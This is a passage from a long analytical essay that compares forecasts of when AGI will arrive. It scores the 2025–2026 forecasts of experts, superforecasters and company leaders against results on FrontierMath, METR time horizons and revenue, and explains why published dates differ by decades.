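| 99% | 7.5 minutes | 19 months |
| 99.9% | 45 seconds | 32 months |

The second column is a good argument against the idea that a model with a three-hour horizon can replace an employee. The third column shows why the same argument doesn't support a forecast of 2050. If horizons keep doubling at the rate Kokotajlo assumed in April, models will reach a 99% success rate on tasks of any given length about a year and a half after they reach 80%. A flatter curve would lengthen that gap, to 31 months if b were 0.6.

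Forecasts of later dates depend on the curve being wrong at high success rates. Models might have a small, persistent failure rate that doesn't depend on task length, for instance because they misread one instruction in fifty. They could then never reach 99% success, however long their 80% horizon became. Tests can't easily rule this out, because distinguishing 99% from 98% requires hundreds of attempts on tasks that are free of errors.

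### Learning on the job

A new employee may be much more useful after a year than in the first month. Today's models learn mostly during training, before anyone puts them to work. Afterwards a model can keep notes, but its network normally stays the same until the developer trains a new version. Many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier is always late or how a particular manager likes to hear bad news. If AI needs a new way of learning to pick this up, AGI may have to wait until researchers discover one.

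The humanoid test is a small example. After five practice attempts at a task, Artificial Analysis let each model keep only the notes and code it had written. With these, Astra played the piano without a mistake in ten new rooms, but no model could load a dishwasher reliably. Learning from demonstrations is also slow. The designer quoted by Scientific American says a person typically steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before it can do the task alone.

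Those who expect AGI soon doubt that the missing ability needs a breakthrough. A model can read thousands of pages of notes in seconds, so good notes might largely replace long experience. Nvidia's perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games supports this to some extent, because the software around the model included a lasting memory. Developers also release new versions every few months and can train each one on what people learned from using the last.

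Notes probably work better for facts than for skills. A model can learn from its notes that a supplier is always late, but nobody becomes a surgeon by reading about surgery. LEAP's definition of AGI compares the system with professionals in the 90th percentile, who typically have years of experience in their own workplace, so a system that always performed like a new hire in their first week would often fail. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much models improve over months in one job, so this argument is hard to confirm or dismiss. It is also one of the few that could add decades to a forecast, because there is no limit on how long a missing discovery could take.

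### Data, chips and money

Even if AI needs no new discovery, the inputs behind recent progress may not keep growing as fast. This is the position of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, which included the AI researchers Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

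According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data. It thinks new high-quality data is running short and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. Investment in data centers and chips has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The panel finds no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or company returns and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". Local opposition is another limit, and Constantin notes that US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

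Spending on computing can't grow at recent rates for long. If one company spent a hypothetical $100 billion in 2026 and doubled that every year, it would spend $1.6 trillion in 2030 and $12.8 trillion in 2033, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Growth would have to slow before then unless AI was already transforming the economy.

Limits on chips and money lead to very late arrival dates mainly when other obstacles already make AGI distant. Suppose AGI is four years away at today's pace and would arrive at the end of 2030. If progress immediately fell to half that pace, AGI would arrive at the end of 2034. Progress would have to fall to a sixth of today's pace to delay it until the end of 2050. If AGI is instead twelve years away at today's pace, halving the pace is enough to delay it until then.

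They also affect the shape of a forecast. If inputs grow quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, AGI is more likely in each of the next few years than in any single year of the 2040s, even if the forecast's median is in the 2040s. Samotsvety's forecast has this shape.

The AI100 panel expects the next phase of progress to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. If AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, as METR found at Anthropic, progress may need less growth in chips, although researchers still need chips for their experiments. Profits are also a poor guide to ability, because a company with a very capable model can lose money by spending heavily on the next one. Development would slow if investors lost patience. The panel may be right to worry about that, but it also warned that its report would be "out of date by the time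 you read it".

### Slow adoption

The most developed argument for gradual change is about how slowly society adopts AI, not when AGI will arrive. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set it out in April 2025 and was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies change the world enormously, but firms, professions and governments need a long time to reorganize around them. In some fields, adoption lags decades behind invention.

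In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They would like regulators to look for faster ways of testing, so they don't treat this delay as permanent. They also mention the continued resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

None of this directly delays AGI under most definitions, which require only that machines could do the work or, in LEAP's case, that a capable system is on sale. If an AI could do an accountant's whole job in 2030 but most firms kept their accountants until 2050, AGI would still have arrived in 2030 as far as accounting is concerned. A forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy therefore doesn't imply that AGI is decades away.

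In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood the thesis. An impressive model doesn't refute it either. Their view and a forecast of AGI in 2028 could in principle both be right. But they also say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, partly because many people who expect superintelligence soon think it would simply overcome the obstacles to its use.

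Slow adoption can still delay AGI indirectly. If firms buy less AI, developers earn less and can afford fewer chips. Developers also learn less about jobs that AI isn't yet allowed to try, which may matter most for the work that is hardest to grade. A model can't learn from running a hospital ward for a year unless some hospital lets it. But a few willing hospitals could supply a great deal of experience, even if the rest took another twenty years to follow.

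## How the forecasts compare with what happened in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI for 2030 or 2050 yet, but many of the same people made forecasts for dates that have now passed. In October 2026 Todd compared several of these with the results and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Those who expected faster progress than occurred were mostly leaders of AI companies.

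Many of Todd's comparisons use forecasts from LEAP. Another set comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than LEAP's experts or the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

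| Forecast | Group | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% by about the start of 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
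| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts in 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize class | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters' 2024 accuracy | LEAP superforecasters | 2028 | About level in July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
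| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Things due within six months | Company leaders | 6 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None | None |
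| ARC-AGI-3 score | No forecast | – | Under 1% in March 2026, 70.3% in November |

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast models can improve on a benchmark, though it can't test most of these forecasts because they were made before its release in March 2026. When it launched, people could solve all of its games, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

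### Mathematics and programming

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems so hard that a doctoral student might spend several days on one. A computer can check the answers. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and that only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. AI reached 94% in 2026. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but AI was already at 40% at the end of 2025.

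Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misjudged how scores rise. They tend to follow an S-curve, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

On such an S-curve, the odds of a correct answer (the percentage right divided by the percentage wrong) grow by a constant factor each year. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, which is odds of 0.32. A year later the record was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69, a 2.2-fold increase. At that rate, the score would have reached 94%, or odds of 15.7, around the start of 2030. AI reached that score in about nine months. A forecaster who correctly assumed an S-curve but extended the pace of 2025 would therefore have been more than three years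 late. LEAP's experts expected even slower progress than that, since the pace of 2025 would have produced their 75% by the end of 2027.

The AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but many of them answered after o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that among those who answered before o3, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024.

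LEAP's experts gave median forecasts of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight, a difference of three problems. With so few problems, a model that solves a third of them on average could get anywhere from two to eight right. The experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

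The biggest error was in the forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind, four years later than in the 2023 survey. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey nevertheless ends with "sooner than we thought".

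In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over how much of the credit belongs to earlier human research. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that a computer can check (AIAIAI.FYI, *Math*). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the long-standing problems that people have resolved with substantial help from AI.

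LEAP's experts came closer than the surveyed researchers. Their question also counted substantial help from AI, so the dispute over credit hardly affects it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The result doesn't show that this expert was unreasonable, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But the experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter 10% or less. Someone who had equally trusted an expert who said 50% and one who said 10% should now favor the first by five to one on this question.

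Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Experts had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. In 2022 they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*), but a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

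### Time horizons and forecasting

There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated growth in METR's time horizon, though it is slightly weaker than Todd suggests. He writes that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that AI had reached this by April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so METR's May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview exceeded only the public's median.

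But almost eight months of the year remained. The horizon would have to double every 216 days to grow from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened, to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is close to Greenblatt's long-run figure of 210 days and much slower than his figure of 135 days for 2025. The experts' median therefore implies that the recent faster growth would stop, though they may not have reasoned this way. Even at the long-run rate, the horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's level to 6.8 hours by the end of December, twice the experts' median. Todd's own forecast was six hours.

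Superforecasters did best at predicting AI's progress in forecasting itself. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasters with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033 (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). By July 2026 several models were about level with the superforecasters' score (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

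Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecaster program, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI keeps improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI now forecasts as well as the best people do today, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because they were about beating the 2024 score. Superforecasters predicted a slightly longer METR time horizon than experts did, so Todd's claim that they underestimated AI the most holds only for some questions.

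### Revenue and old starting points

The AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

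Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421, made much the same mistake. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast about $17 billion, which was too low. She was also too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Both errors are the opposite of what one would expect from the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but is little use in practice.

Revenue forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of the year, $225 billion, may have been too high.

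An outdated starting figure may also explain a forecasting error that Todd counts against LEAP's panel. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. But according to Murphy and colleagues, the Institute had told panelists that the share in late 2024 was 2%, and a later version of the study behind this figure put it at 4.1%. So the panelists expected the share to double, but it seems to have grown only about 1.4-fold.

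### Forecasts that were too high or too early

Respondents to the same AI Digest survey overestimated some outcomes. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model scored 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

The State of AI Report has a longer record of forecasting about a year ahead. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and later graded, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Most of the predictions were that something would happen within twelve months, so most of the failures were presumably things that didn't happen in time, which is a different kind of mistake from those made by people answering a panel's questions.

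Company leaders' forecasts were also too early, as the AI Forecast Ledger's verdicts on Musk, Amodei and Altman showed. Todd thinks they were only a little too early. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. For example, Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code missed, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. Believing the claim and adding a year would have been more accurate than ignoring it.

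It is risky to apply the rule to longer forecasts. A delay of up to 12 months on a six-month claim could mean that leaders are up to about a year too early however far ahead they forecast, or that everything takes up to three times as long as they say. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, about 22 months later. Adding up to a year would put its arrival no later than early 2028, while multiplying the 22 months by up to three could push it back to autumn 2030.

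The rule also leaves out claims that haven't come true yet, because nobody knows how late they will be. Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was almost a year overdue in early December 2026. As more of these claims come true, the average delay can only get longer.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and he counts this among his successes. In late 2025 Murphy and colleagues noted that overall effects on employment were small, although some evidence pointed to less hiring of beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. A year later the Stanford AI100 panel still found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics. This was a fairly easy forecast because broad national statistics seldom change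 much in 18 months. Its success is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects AGI in 2029 can expect an ordinary economy in 2026, as Todd did.

### Whether AGI dates are too late as well

People who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may also be predicting AGI too late. In some forecasts, underestimating recent progress leads almost directly to a later date for AGI. Cotra's Bio Anchors model dated AGI by estimating how much computing power it would need and when developers would have that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow each year, which makes the predicted date later. If, to use an invented figure, AGI needed a million times as much effective compute as today's AI, reaching that level would take ten years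 at 4x growth a year and six years at 10x.

Many people who give dates around 2050 think AI lacks something that benchmarks don't measure, such as judgment or the ability to learn on the job. Their argument for 2050 is no weaker if AI reached a FrontierMath score four years earlier than they predicted.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Almost everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so we can't tell from it how well people who expected HLMI in 2050 or 2060 would have forecast. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about how much we can learn from benchmarks.

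The mathematics result shows the risk of reading too much into any one milestone. In 2023 the surveyed researchers predicted that AI would solve a Millennium-class problem three years after HLMI. AI has now solved two of these problems, but it still can't reliably load a dishwasher. The researchers were badly wrong about mathematics, and part of their error was to think that it was about as hard as everything else put together. Correcting that error should make them expect more from AI in mathematics, but it needn't bring their HLMI date forward by 28 years.

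The forecasts also used benchmarks that favor fast progress. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, the two that were far off were for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which consist of problems with checkable answers. The other three results fell within the ranges he had given. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Epoch AI points out that these tasks are much tidier than real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do the research by itself.

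Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 would be a better test, because several of them are about ordinary messy tasks. She thought AI would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party by then but not a wedding for 100 guests, and that it would learn to play Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June (*Hurtling through 2026*). She also gave only about a 20% chance that AI could write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) were writing in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI could produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour. Mathematics has again advanced faster than a well-informed forecaster expected, but organizing a wedding would be better evidence about AGI.

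Eighteen months is also a small part of the wait in a forecast of 2050. Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster put AGI 25 years away, and AI then made three years' worth of the expected progress by the end of 2026. If progress returns to the expected pace, 22 years remain and AGI arrives at the end of 2048. If it stays twice as fast, 11 years remain and AGI arrives at the end of 2037. The scores from 2025 and 2026 are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is more direct evidence on this question than any benchmark.

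The misses also aren't separate pieces of evidence. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and the Millennium problems probably all moved for the same reason, which is that companies got much better at training models on tasks with checkable results. When n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with the others, a standard formula for how many independent outcomes they are worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

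Four outcomes with an assumed correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent outcomes. Revenue is partly separate evidence, since customers pay for AI that is useful to them, not for its test scores. It is the best evidence in the table against the view that AI is improving only on tests, and even the bullish respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast too little of it.

The longer record is mixed. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament that preceded LEAP did not give advanced AI even odds until 2060, and they put a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI existed (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both they and the subject experts had underestimated AI on three benchmarks, which makes the recent misses look less like bad luck. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*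 reviewed the 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later and judged the researchers' expectations "just right" overall. In the survey after that review, though, researchers put HLMI 13 years earlier than before, so doing well on milestones had not made their long-range date stable.

Todd has a stake in this comparison because he argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics said he had fallen for company hype. One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum copy of the article, complained that Amodei had been saying "2-3 years" for 20 months. A finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred helps Todd answer such critics. His figures mostly match their sources, and he is open about his own failures, but he chose which forecasts to compare. Someone defending a date of 2050 could fill another table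 with SWE-bench, public concern, the economy and the leaders' missed deadlines, but would have much more trouble finding examples in mathematics.

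## Why the published dates differ by decades

The published forecasts range from the end of 2026 to 2116. They are for different events, and forecasters made them at different times over the past four years.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Condition | Chance | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | None stated | Not given | End of 2026 |
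| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | None stated | Not given | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | None stated | Not given | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | End of 2027 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 50% | November 2027 to January 2030 |
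| AI Digest respondents | About the start of 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | None stated | 50% | 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level AI | One or two major breakthroughs | "Maybe" | About 2031 |
| Metaculus users | About June 2026 | An AI that meets four conditions, including a robotics test | None stated | 50% | February 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | An AI that can pass a hard Turing test | None stated | 50% | 2041 |
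| Experts in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | An AI that passes four tests, none with a robot | None stated | 50% | 2046 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI (every task) | No major disruption to science | 50% | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | An AI that passes four tests, none with a robot | None stated | 50% | 2060 |
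| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | FAOL (every occupation) | None stated | 50% | 2116 |

The four forecasts without a probability all come from company leaders or an investor. Amodei's forecast updates the one Anthropic made in March 2025. He made it at Davos, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues at RAND.

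The 2022 rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI in the tournament's question had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn the game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

### What each difference is worth in years

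A forecast's date depends on which event it predicts, and changing the event can move the date by anywhere from a year to several decades. In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence arrives one or two years after coding is fully automated. Metaculus users expect their harder version of general AI more than four years after their easier one. The surveyed researchers' dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation are 69 years apart, although the two should arrive at about the same time. Nobody in the table has dated both non-physical work and all work, so there is no good estimate of how much later a forecast becomes when it requires robots.

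Much the same people can give very different forecasts when AGI is described differently. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change, would arrive by 2070. During the tournament, some of the same people had put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed at 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those two figures gives about 43% by 2070, more than three times the survey's figure. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because more people answered the later survey and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. But ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, which should have raised its estimates.

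Forecasts also differ in how far AI must have spread to count as having arrived. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between AI that exists somewhere, AI in wide use and AI that is visibly changing society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Altman's forecast is about the first of these stages. The public usually gets a model three to six months after a company's own staff, so requiring a commercial product makes a forecast only slightly later, unless the company withholds the model or it costs too much to run.

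Requiring other people to agree that AGI exists could add much more time. The tournament's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the four tests by 2046. They gave a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and an 85% chance that he would by 2100, which implies a 50% chance by around 2056. For superforecasters, the two 50% dates are 2060 and about 2077. Recognition may therefore add 10 to 17 years, though Bostrom might reasonably want more than four tests before calling something AGI, and at most 15 experts answered the question about him.

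The assumptions behind a forecast affect its date more than they seem to, because the later part of most forecasts is so spread out. LEAP's median is 2050 if AGI is assumed to arrive before 2100, and about 2057 without that assumption. The researchers' HLMI date assumes no major disruption to science. A 10% chance of a disaster that permanently stopped the work would delay that date by up to twelve years, since the averaged forecast takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would also lower the AI Futures Project's 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028.

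The researcher survey's results shift by about 20 years depending on whether people are asked to name years or probabilities. Quoting the 50% date also makes forecasts look further apart. 80,000 Hours puts the researchers' 25% date at around 2032 and Metaculus's at 2029, a gap of about three years, while their 50% dates are 14 years apart.

Forecasts also differ because they were collected at different times, which is easy to overlook. Metaculus users moved their forecast for general AI from 2039 to 2033 between early 2023 and mid-2026, and the surveyed researchers moved theirs for HLMI 13 years earlier in fourteen months. Slow publication makes old forecasts look new. Grace and colleagues collected theirs in October 2023, but the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey. AI Impacts had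 run another in December 2024 but did not post the results until September 2026, 21 months later. That same month, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Todd points out that the surveyed researchers hadn't expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054.

Not every date has moved. The Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI was 2028 when the tournament closed in October 2022, and it was still 2028 in 2026.

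Forecasts made on the same day can differ by decades depending on who answers. On 31 October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 for an AI that passes the four tests, and its experts gave 2046. The Metaculus median for general AI that day was 2040, according to Hadshar. That is 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date, even though the Metaculus question is harder because it also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Self-selection among Metaculus users may explain part of the gap.

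Self-selection probably affects the AI Digest survey too, because it recruits through open invitations such as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its median forecast for "HLMI" is 2030. The researcher survey uses the same term, but the AI Digest survey defines it as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. The 17-year gap between that median and the researchers' 2047 therefore comes from differences in the event being forecast and the survey date, as well as in who responded.

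| What changes | Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Every task or every occupation, researcher survey | 69 years |
| Event | Metaculus's two versions of general AI | More than 4 years |
| Recognition | Four tests or Bostrom's agreement, 2022 | About 10 years for experts, 17 for superforecasters |
| Release | Internal model or public model | 3 to 6 months |
| Condition | LEAP with and without "before 2100" | About 7 years |
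| Wording | Naming years or probabilities for HLMI | 20 years |
| Aggregation | HLMI alone, or HLMI and FAOL combined by medians | 26 years |
| Date of asking | Metaculus, early 2023 and mid-2026 | 6 years |
| Date of asking | Researchers, 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
| People | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 14 years, superforecasters later |
| People | Experts and superforecasters, 2026 | 3 years, superforecasters earlier |

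These numbers shouldn't be added up, because some overlap and others work in opposite directions. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than the one for HLMI, but it also requires a panel to agree, which should make it later. Still, several of the differences are about as large as the gap between a leader's forecast of 2027 and LEAP's of 2050, so two published dates can be 20 years apart even if the forecasters agree completely about the technology.

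### What each method can show

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI. Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it. Its account of the methods is a useful one:

| Method | What it can show | Why its date for AGI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | The range of opinion in the field, and how it changes | Wording changes the answers, and researchers have no record of predicting AGI |
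| Forecasting sites and prediction markets | How informed people react to news, within days | Bettors would have to tie up money for decades, and the question needs an event that someone can check |
| Models based on computing power | Which assumptions lead to which date | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and matching it may not produce AGI |
| Extrapolation of trends | How fast measured abilities have grown | A trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and benchmarks may not measure general ability |
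| Investment by technology companies | That companies will risk money on their expectations | The companies that invest most also make the boldest claims, and some may spend only to keep up with rivals |

Sarma and colleagues consider the trends in computing power and investment robust, along with the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates, but they consider any specific year weak evidence. Their ratings describe how consistent a signal is, not how accurate. The Metaculus forecast's move from about 2070 to 2033 is good evidence that forecasters changed their minds, but it doesn't show that 2033 is right.

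They also argue that the movement means more because several independent methods show it. That is true only if the methods are independent, and the notes from the 2022 tournament are a reason to doubt that they are.

### Herding, anchoring and the lack of feedback

Herding means moving a forecast toward what other forecasters have said. In a summary of its reasoning, one of the tournament's teams suggested that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question, naming Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community. Another summary cited the latest AI Impacts survey at the time, which gave 2059. It also cited the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2060 after combining expert opinion, Cotra's computing model and a method based on historical base rates.

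It makes sense for forecasters to learn from people who know more, but readers then shouldn't count all the results as separate evidence. By the end of 2022, two surveys, Karnofsky and the tournament's superforecasters all had medians at or near 2060, although at least one team in the tournament had been reading the others' numbers. Herding can't fully explain the agreement, since the experts in the same tournament had access to the same forecasts and gave 2046.

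People may also stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's 80% time horizon. All three groups expected roughly double the current record by the end of the year, but their dates for when the horizon would reach eight hours ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public. Perhaps everyone started from the current record and doubled it. This suggests anchoring but doesn't prove it, because the groups might have good reasons to agree about the near future and disagree only about what comes later.

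Forecasters normally correct such habits by finding out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone whose median date for AGI is 2050 has to wait 24 years, and a single result would be weak evidence of whether 50% was the right probability. An analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. An early date may attract money and researchers and speed up the work, or it may alarm governments into slowing it down.

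The same line of research found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter what year they are asked. If that is a habit, a date around 2050 reflects the habit more than evidence about AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the finding rests on limited data. Most of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets. People who thought AI was a century away may also have seen little reason to publish a date, which would leave mostly shorter forecasts in the data.

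Newer forecasts fit the pattern only in part:

| Forecast | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Metaculus users, 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| Researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 2046 | 24 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 2041 | 18 |
| Researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
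| Metaculus users, 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

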